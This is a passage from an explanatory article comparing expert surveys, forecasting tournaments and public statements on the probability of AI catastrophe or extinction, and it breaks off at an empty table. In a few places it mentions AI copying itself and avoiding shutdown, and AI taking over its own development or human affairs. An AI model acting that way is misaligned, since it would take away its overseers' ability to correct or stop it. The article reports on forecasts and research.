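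In the UCL survey, researchers were also more optimistic than the British public. Both groups chose the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public thought AI couldn't improve people's lives at all, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. And 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes a newer study in which experts were again more optimistic than the public. Experts can be optimistic and still see a real chance of extinction, as many of ESPAI's optimists did.

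### Reading the next headline

The table puts the surveys side by side. The dates are when people answered, where known.

| Who answered | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 authors at leading AI venues (ESPAI) | 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% |
| 3,718 authors of papers on AI (UCL) | Summer 2024 | Greatest worry about AI | 3% named existential risk |
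| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |
| 89 people at a Harvard talk | March 2026 | ESPAI's question, assuming largely unimpeded AI companies | Median in the 40–60% band before the talk |
| 1,013 AI experts (Pew) | 2024 | More excited or more concerned about AI in daily life | 47% more excited, 15% more concerned |
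| 2,352 AI scientists (Bao and colleagues) | Probably 2022 or earlier | Risks and benefits of AI for society | 41% saw high risks and high benefits |
| College graduates (Karger and colleagues) | Published in 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 2% as a percentage, 1 in 30 million as odds |

A few questions are enough to catch most misleading headlines about what AI experts think:

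- Did people give a probability, name their greatest worry, or weigh benefits against risks?
- Is the number a median, a mean, or the share of people who gave some answer?
- Did the question cover only extinction, or disempowerment as well? Did it specify AI as the cause, and a deadline?
- Did people write a percentage, choose a band, or give odds?
- Who received the invitation, and would someone who saw no danger have bothered to accept it?
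- Does the response rate count everyone who started the survey, or only those whose answers the researchers used?
- When did people answer, as opposed to when the results came out?

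## Do trained forecasters agree with AI specialists, and who has been more accurate?

Forecasting tournaments pay participants for accuracy and keep their answers to score later, whereas surveys about the distant future rarely reward people for being right. Tournaments also let researchers compare specialists with superforecasters, who usually know less about AI but have a proven record of prediction. In one 2022 tournament, the AI specialists thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The specialists have since been more accurate about how fast AI would improve, but this is only weak evidence that their estimate of extinction risk is better.

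### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists, 32 of whom worked on AI and the rest on pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change or long-run risks in general. Participants refined their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons, and the institute gave prizes for good arguments.

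Nobody can be rewarded now for being right about 2100, so the institute used *reciprocal scoring* for questions beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and specialists would say. The closer those predictions came, the better they scored. The hope is that someone who understands a question well can predict what other careful people will conclude, but the method also rewards people for simply knowing how their colleagues think.

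Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

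The tournament counted any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. It did not count disempowerment, so the specialists' 3% covers fewer outcomes than ESPAI's 5%. People often confuse the tournament's figures for extinction from AI with its medians for extinction from any cause, which were 6% for specialists and 1% for superforecasters.

The 3% figure comes from only 29 people, who were not a random sample of AI researchers. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many of the specialists had probably been worried about AI long before they signed up.

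Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives about 25% for the specialists and 18% for the superforecasters. These ratios are rough, because a ratio of two medians needn't match any one person's opinion. Still, they suggest that the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

The two groups disagreed less about what to do. When the institute asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing existential risks, or how to assign 100 new researchers, both gave AI the largest share. That is consistent with the superforecasters' low estimates, since they also put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at only 0.074%.

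Forecasters with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI, and the top fifth of AI specialists gave 0.24%. This would favour the low estimates if reciprocal scores predicted accuracy about 2100, but nobody knows whether they do. The specialists' figure also comes from only five people. Superforecasters scored better overall only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community who often discuss forecasts together, so their higher scores may be little evidence of how well they understand AI.

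### Why the debate changed few minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and doing so more freely on distant questions because they would never be embarrassed by the result. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the far future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

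The first of these patterns also has an innocent explanation, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous around 2045 would give ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100.

Some participants blamed the format. The two groups had been working for months and were losing motivation by the time they began to exchange arguments, and they found written comment threads a poor way to discuss such a complicated subject.

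*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more intensive version that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were specialists concerned about AI, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

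At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate may have contributed little to even this small convergence, since many participants attributed changes in their forecasts to something other than the arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

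The institute also asked both groups to look for *cruxes*, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said a real demonstration would make them more worried. The concerned group would worry less if years went by without one.

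Participants expected one of the top cruxes to close the gap by only about 5%, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. That is an average over the possible answers, so a question with a one in twenty chance of ending the disagreement, and otherwise no effect, would give the same figure. Most other cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

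The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics thought that AI would need physical as well as mental abilities to do severe harm, and that killing everyone would be difficult. They also expected society to respond to the danger better than the concerned group did.

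Over a thousand years, the two groups' forecasts were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. These outcomes are far broader than extinction alone, so the similar forecasts don't mean that the sceptics shared the concerned group's view. But many sceptics considered their own forecasts for this century worryingly high.

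These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the fact that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps.

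Readers of the institute's summary argued about that last difference. One thought that an argument that fails to persuade people chosen for their good judgement is probably not good enough, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. Another replied that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to argue at length because there are no past cases to cite. That explains the argument's length but doesn't make it more reliable. A third noted that the concerned group's own summary began with the claim that humanity's survival requires many things to go right, which would make the optimists the ones relying on a long chain of events.

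### Forecasts from 2026

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends new questions about AI roughly every month to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, so they are a broader group than XPT's AI specialists.

The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

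| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The 10% is therefore the experts' estimate of the chance of disaster if AI became this capable within about four years, not their overall estimate of the danger. It also covers disasters short of extinction, since one that killed one person in eight would count.

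Both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress would raise the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Some doubted that any disaster would reach the 10% threshold, because they expected smaller ones to prompt governments to impose safeguards first. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI, compared with about 30% if progress is slow.

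The institute's published highlights give only the experts' medians for these questions, so they don't show whether the gap with superforecasters has narrowed since 2022. They do compare the groups on a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks.

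Superforecasters were slightly more confident than the experts that AI would cause a serious accident or attack, so they are not generally complacent about it. But 50 deaths is far fewer than the roughly 800 million needed for a catastrophe, so someone can be nearly certain of the first and still think the second extremely unlikely.

In a tenth wave, which ended on 7 July, the same panel forecast the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress was rapid and 85 if it was slow. The median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 was 500,000 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. Experts expected rapid progress to save the most lives if no catastrophe happened,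 though they also considered it the most dangerous scenario.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

Turning these conditional forecasts into an overall risk requires a probability for each scenario. LEAP's first report, in 2025, seemed to provide these probabilities. It stated that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, with a third scenario for moderate progress.

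But the question asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A reader pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote could have a 90% chance of victory.

Suppose one expert is sure that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could reasonably answer 23%, but the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", and the second sees a 23% chance.

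The institute accepted the criticism and corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The same reader had also complained that even the slow scenario described very capable AI, which left no good option for people who expected less. One of the report's authors replied that the instructions asked only for the best match, so anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow".

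Multiplying 23% by the ninth wave's 10% would therefore not give the risk from rapid progress, tempting as the calculation is.

### Who has been right so far

By mid-2025, 38 of XPT's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had expected too little from AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports. This table shows the probability they had given to what actually happened:

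| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad result favours the specialists by 8.6/2.3, or nearly 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1, but the outcomes weren't independent. All four depended largely on how quickly language models improved, so someone who underestimated that would have been wrong about all of them. The combined evidence is probably much closer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

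The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. The specialists also expected more from AI than the superforecasters did, but in that case their higher expectations made them more accurate.

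Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat the simple assumption that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, which favors both assumptions. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's, but it did not clearly beat extending current trends.

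A different group was good at predicting AI benchmark results for 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed predictions for that year by 421 people whom the website AI Digest had recruited, mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most had only a few years' experience in AI. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

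| | Around the start of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

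These forecasters predicted test scores well but underestimated revenue by nearly half and expected the public to become more concerned than it did. Those who thought human-level AI would arrive by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI had passed 32% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Most LEAP panellists expected a lower score than Todd did, so their forecasts were further off.

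Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with an 80% success rate, but it could do so by April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July.

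AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. AI Impacts has now released results from the 2024 round of ESPAI, which Todd cites. More than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

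Todd scored forecasts for December in October, when a forecast could already have proved too low but not yet too high, so the count will include too many underestimates. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may still prove too high. But the errors about mathematics are much too large to be explained by the early scoring. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic growth or employment.

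A few people instead overestimated the speed of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace they had described. They later raised this to about 75%, at which twelve months of progress in the scenario would take sixteen. They were assessing their own work, and the range of 70% to 90% that Todd quotes also comes from their organisation. Todd nonetheless counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

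### What the errors imply about extinction

In XPT, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to views on existential risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. The scores cover 38 questions on many subjects, so a weak relationship, or one that exists only for AI, could easily go undetected. But nobody can currently cite a forecaster's record as evidence for a high or low estimate of extinction risk.

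The specialists' better record on AI progress lends at most limited support to their higher estimates of extinction risk, because the two sides disagreed mostly about what powerful AI would do rather than how soon it would arrive. After XPT, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The specialists' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

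Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on how governments and companies respond to it, and predicting their response is a different skill from extrapolating test scores. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) uses the example of an earlier scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The scenario's technical forecasts mostly held up, but those about politics and culture mostly didn't. The forecasters who were right about benchmarks have no comparable record of predicting how governments and companies will respond.

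Even so, superforecasters have some reason to raise their estimates. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration doubted that humanity could die out quickly, partly because the world usually changes slowly. AI has changed quickly, so that assumption is a less reliable guide to what AI will do next.

Another of the forecasts for 2025 concerned danger more directly than a mathematics score does. Epoch AI reports that the 421 forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise, from "medium" to "high", its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Many of the forecasters had doubted that AI could give much useful help to people with only basic training. The rating is the company's own judgement of what its product might enable, which is far less serious than an actual attack, let alone extinction. Still, the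 forecasters underestimated this hazard even though they were already unusually worried about AI.

AI systems may soon offer a third set of forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and asks how far this success will extend to less ordinary ones, such as how likely one event is if another happens first. Even when an AI predicts elections well, it will be uncertain, as it is with superforecasters, whether that skill carries over to estimating the probability of extinction by 2100.

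More of the human forecasts will resolve in 2030. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and AI specialists 9%, that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he has, the specialists will again have been more accurate about how fast AI would progress. Finding out whether AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down would tell people more about the danger, and both sides agreed in advance that the answer should change their minds.

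## How have expert views on AI risk moved over time?

Since 2022, AI researchers have come to expect human-level AI much sooner, but their typical estimate of the chance that it will end in catastrophe has hardly changed. Views on timing and risk are easy to confuse because someone who expects powerful AI soon can sound as if they also think it is more dangerous.

### Surveys before 2016

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, asking among other things about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes this poll and another from a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research. At the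 conference, 81% of those who voted thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it.

Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, but their paper reached the online repository arXiv only in 2025, so it is easy to mistake for recent work. They asked respondents when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They then asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist one day and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

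| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median date | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| **All** | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

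The overall figure of 18% mostly reflects the first two groups, which supplied two thirds of the replies. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences those groups attended, and the invitation told everyone that Bostrom would use the results in a book on superintelligence. The other two groups, who mostly did technical work, gave an average of about 7%.

Experts' predicted dates were already only loosely connected to their estimates of risk. The philosophers and the most-cited authors gave almost the same date, but the philosophers thought catastrophe was more than twice as likely.

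### ESPAI from 2016 to 2024

ESPAI, the survey of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, reused Müller and Bostrom's question about long-run outcomes with small changes. Its definition of human-level AI was much stricter and required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Year | Respondents | 50% chance of human-level AI by | Extremely bad outcome, median | Extremely bad outcome, mean |
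|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352, from two venues | 2061 | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 738, from two venues | 2060 | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 2,778, from six venues | 2047 | 5% | 9% |

The shift from Müller and Bostrom's 2040 to ESPAI's 2061 doesn't show that researchers had become more cautious, because ESPAI used a stricter definition. The risk figures are also hard to compare. The 9% mean in 2023 is half the 18% from all of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, but almost the same as the 8% from the most-cited authors.

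In ESPAI, the expected date of human-level AI moved one year earlier in the six years to 2022, then 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during those fourteen months. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, but that tendency alone would have moved ESPAI's date a year later with each passing year.

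The size of the change is less certain than its direction. The researchers calculate the dates in the table rather than asking respondents for them directly. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fit a curve to each person's answers and then average the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve judgement. Small changes to the code moved the 2022 result from 2059 to 2060.

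Respondents also gave much later dates when Grace and colleagues asked about occupations instead of tasks. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116, 48 years earlier than the 2022 answer. For the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the predicted dates moved earlier by an average of just one year, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their forecasts for AI as a whole far more than for specific tasks.

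The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys. The mean fell between 2022 and 2023, and the share of respondents who put the probability at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The samples were too large for chance to explain the drop. But respondents also gave extremely good outcomes a lower probability, so their answers moved towards the middle rather than becoming more hopeful. Grace and colleagues also changed the order of some questions, which may have affected the results.

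Answers to the direct questions about extinction or similar disempowerment show no such fall. For AI advances in general, the mean was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the median was 5% in both years. For loss of control, the mean was 20.5% in 2022 and 19.4% in 2023, and the median was 10% in both years. Only 149 people answered the general question in 2022, so the survey could easily have missed a change of three points in either direction.

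AI Impacts does not appear to have published the answers on extinction from its 2024 survey. Researchers in that survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054, slightly later than the 2023 forecast of 27 years, or about 2050. If the two figures are comparable, researchers had become slightly more pessimistic about AI's mathematical ability shortly before it improved greatly.

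The mood was similar in a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). The models behind the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 descended from those approaches, but developers had added new training methods as well as scale, so the 76% may still have been right that scaling alone was unlikely to be enough. People who quote the figure as current opinion are describing researchers who answered before those breakthroughs. The question also didn't measure views on risk, since someone can doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still fear AGI built another way.

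### Why the risk estimate stayed at 5%

The wording of ESPAI's question about extremely bad outcomes is much of the explanation. Respondents have to assume that human-level AI will exist "at some point" and judge its effects "in the long run". A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that it will go terribly wrong should therefore answer 5% whether they expect it in 2047 or 2060.

Expecting human-level AI sooner has more effect on estimates of the risk within a fixed period. Suppose a researcher thinks human-level AI has a 5% chance of being disastrous, and raises the chance that it arrives by 2050 from 40% to 55%. The chance that disastrous AI arrives by 2050 then rises from 2% (0.40 × 0.05) to 2.75% (0.55 × 0.05), even though the researcher's view of the technology hasn't changed. ESPAI had no question with a deadline until 2023, when it added one about the next 100 years. A 13-year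 shift in timelines makes little difference over a century, but it would affect answers to a question about extinction by 2050 much more.

Earlier arrival could also make AI itself more dangerous, because it would leave less time to prepare. The experts on the LEAP panel think so, as their forecasts for rapid and slow progress showed. If ESPAI's respondents had reasoned the same way, their risk estimates should have risen at least a little in 2023.

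Respondents may not have connected the question of when human-level AI would arrive with the question of how risky it would be. Their answers about what would follow human-level AI barely changed between 2016 and 2023. In all three surveys, the median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching human level, and a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically in those two years. Respondents who had changed their minds about the arrival date but not about what would follow had no obvious reason to revise their estimates of the risk.

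Rounding also makes the median less likely to change. Most people answer with numbers like 1%, 5% or 10%, so a researcher who has become slightly more worried will often answer 5% again. But rounding can't have masked a large increase, because that would have raised the share answering 10% or more, which fell or stayed about the same.

The stable median might also conceal some veterans becoming *less* worried, though ESPAI can't show whether they did. The median respondent in 2023 had spent five years in their area of AI, so at least half had entered it since the 2016 survey. These newcomers seem to have been more worried than veterans, and their influx would tend to push the estimate up. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) shows that 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 54% of those with five or more years in their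 field and 51% of those with ten or more.

Experts' attitudes to policy may have changed more than their estimates of the risk. In 2023, 35% of ESPAI's respondents said that slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, and the samples probably do too, so the comparison only hints at a change. But a researcher could have switched from favouring faster progress to favouring a slowdown while still putting the risk at 5%, because the danger now seemed close.

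### Asking the same people again

ESPAI invites a new set of authors each time, so it can show how opinion in the field has changed, but not whether individual researchers have changed their minds. Suppose 100 researchers all put a risk at 2%. A year later they all say 10%, but 150 newcomers have joined the field and say 2%. The median is still 2%, even though all of the original researchers have raised their estimates.

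In a *panel*, researchers question the same people repeatedly, which would reveal this. But some members drop out, and those who stay may pay more attention to the subject because they expect more questions. A panel also becomes less representative as new people enter the field.

LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year project, is the best panel on AI so far. Its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question for the first time, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both versions. The question asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium such as agriculture. It did not ask for a date, although the title of the write-up, the Forecasting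 Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), suggests that it did.

| | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and nearly caught up with them. Most individuals moved very little over the nine months: 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than a level. Two ordinary surveys would have shown the small rise in the average but not how many people had moved down.

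The scale measures the size of AI's impact, so both a cure for cancer and a devastating war would score highly. The panel's answers therefore show that its members expect AI to matter more than they did before, but not that they are more afraid of it. LEAP asked the panel about catastrophe a month later, in the ninth wave, and has not yet repeated those questions. The closest thing to a repeated measurement of the same people's views on risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate in 2023, during which the concerned group became slightly less worried and the sceptics' views barely changed.

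The eighth wave also included a question about AGI, defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because the 2050 date is conditional on that agreement, the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and an even chance somewhat later.

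This was the first time LEAP had asked about AGI in this form, so the answers can't show whether experts' views have changed. They also don't show that experts have become more conservative since ESPAI's estimate of 2047, because LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers and the two surveys use different definitions.

### People who changed their minds

Surveys seldom record why experts change their views, but prominent researchers often explain their reasons in public. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks laid the foundations of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. One reason was that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it instantly, which brains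 can't do. This persuaded him that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence, which affected his view of the danger as well as his timeline. In December 2024 he estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within three decades, having earlier said 10%.

Yoshua Bengio made a similar change in 2023. Impressed by ChatGPT and its successor, he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or longer to between five and twenty years. He became more worried largely because nobody knew how to make such systems reliably do what people intended, and there now seemed to be little time to find out. He has since become less worried about the risk, without lengthening his timeline. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that he was much more optimistic because he thought his research group had found a promising way to build AI that has no goals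 of its own.

Most changes in expert views in 2026 were about timing. The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, regularly forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. They gave technical reasons, including a new version of METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and results from newer models. In November they moved their forecasts earlier again and said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. This time their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

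The same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel interviews AI researchers but isn't one, so his change of mind is better evidence of what they have been telling him than of an independent judgement.

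Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast that November, expects a longer wait. He gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for the full automation of work. A forecast of 2040 counted as sceptical by late 2026, but it would have been radical in 2023, when ESPAI's respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116.

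These people are not a representative sample, because the news covers famous scientists who become alarmed but not those whose views stay the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that even expert surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about the field's potential, and people who publish their personal timelines are presumably an even more skewed group. Among all members of LEAP's panel, large moves down were nearly as common as large moves up.

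It is sometimes hard to tell whether an expert has come to see disaster as more likely or only as closer. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that leading figures in the field backed him. Christiano had worked on the problem for at least a decade, so the new element may mainly be the timing. Someone who had always put the chance of disaster at one in five would sound much more alarmed on learning that it might come next year, even if their estimate had not risen.

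The AI pioneer Yann LeCun is the clearest example of an expert who has come to expect human-level AI soon but sees almost no existential risk. He was long among the best-known critics of the idea that language models would lead to human-level AI, but has since said that he expects human-level AI within several years. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero.

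## What do open letters and public statements show?

Open letters get more attention than surveys, but they are weaker evidence of what experts think. A signature shows that a named person agreed to sign a particular text, but not why they signed or how strongly they believe it. A list of signatures also doesn't show how many people declined. If 30 of 100 scientists surveyed call a danger serious, readers know that the other 70 didn't, but if the same 30 sign an open letter, readers can't tell whether the rest disagreed, ignored the email or never received it.

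### Four statements on AI

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, called for a pause in AI development. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, and employees of AI companies issued a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026.

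| Statement | Claim | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
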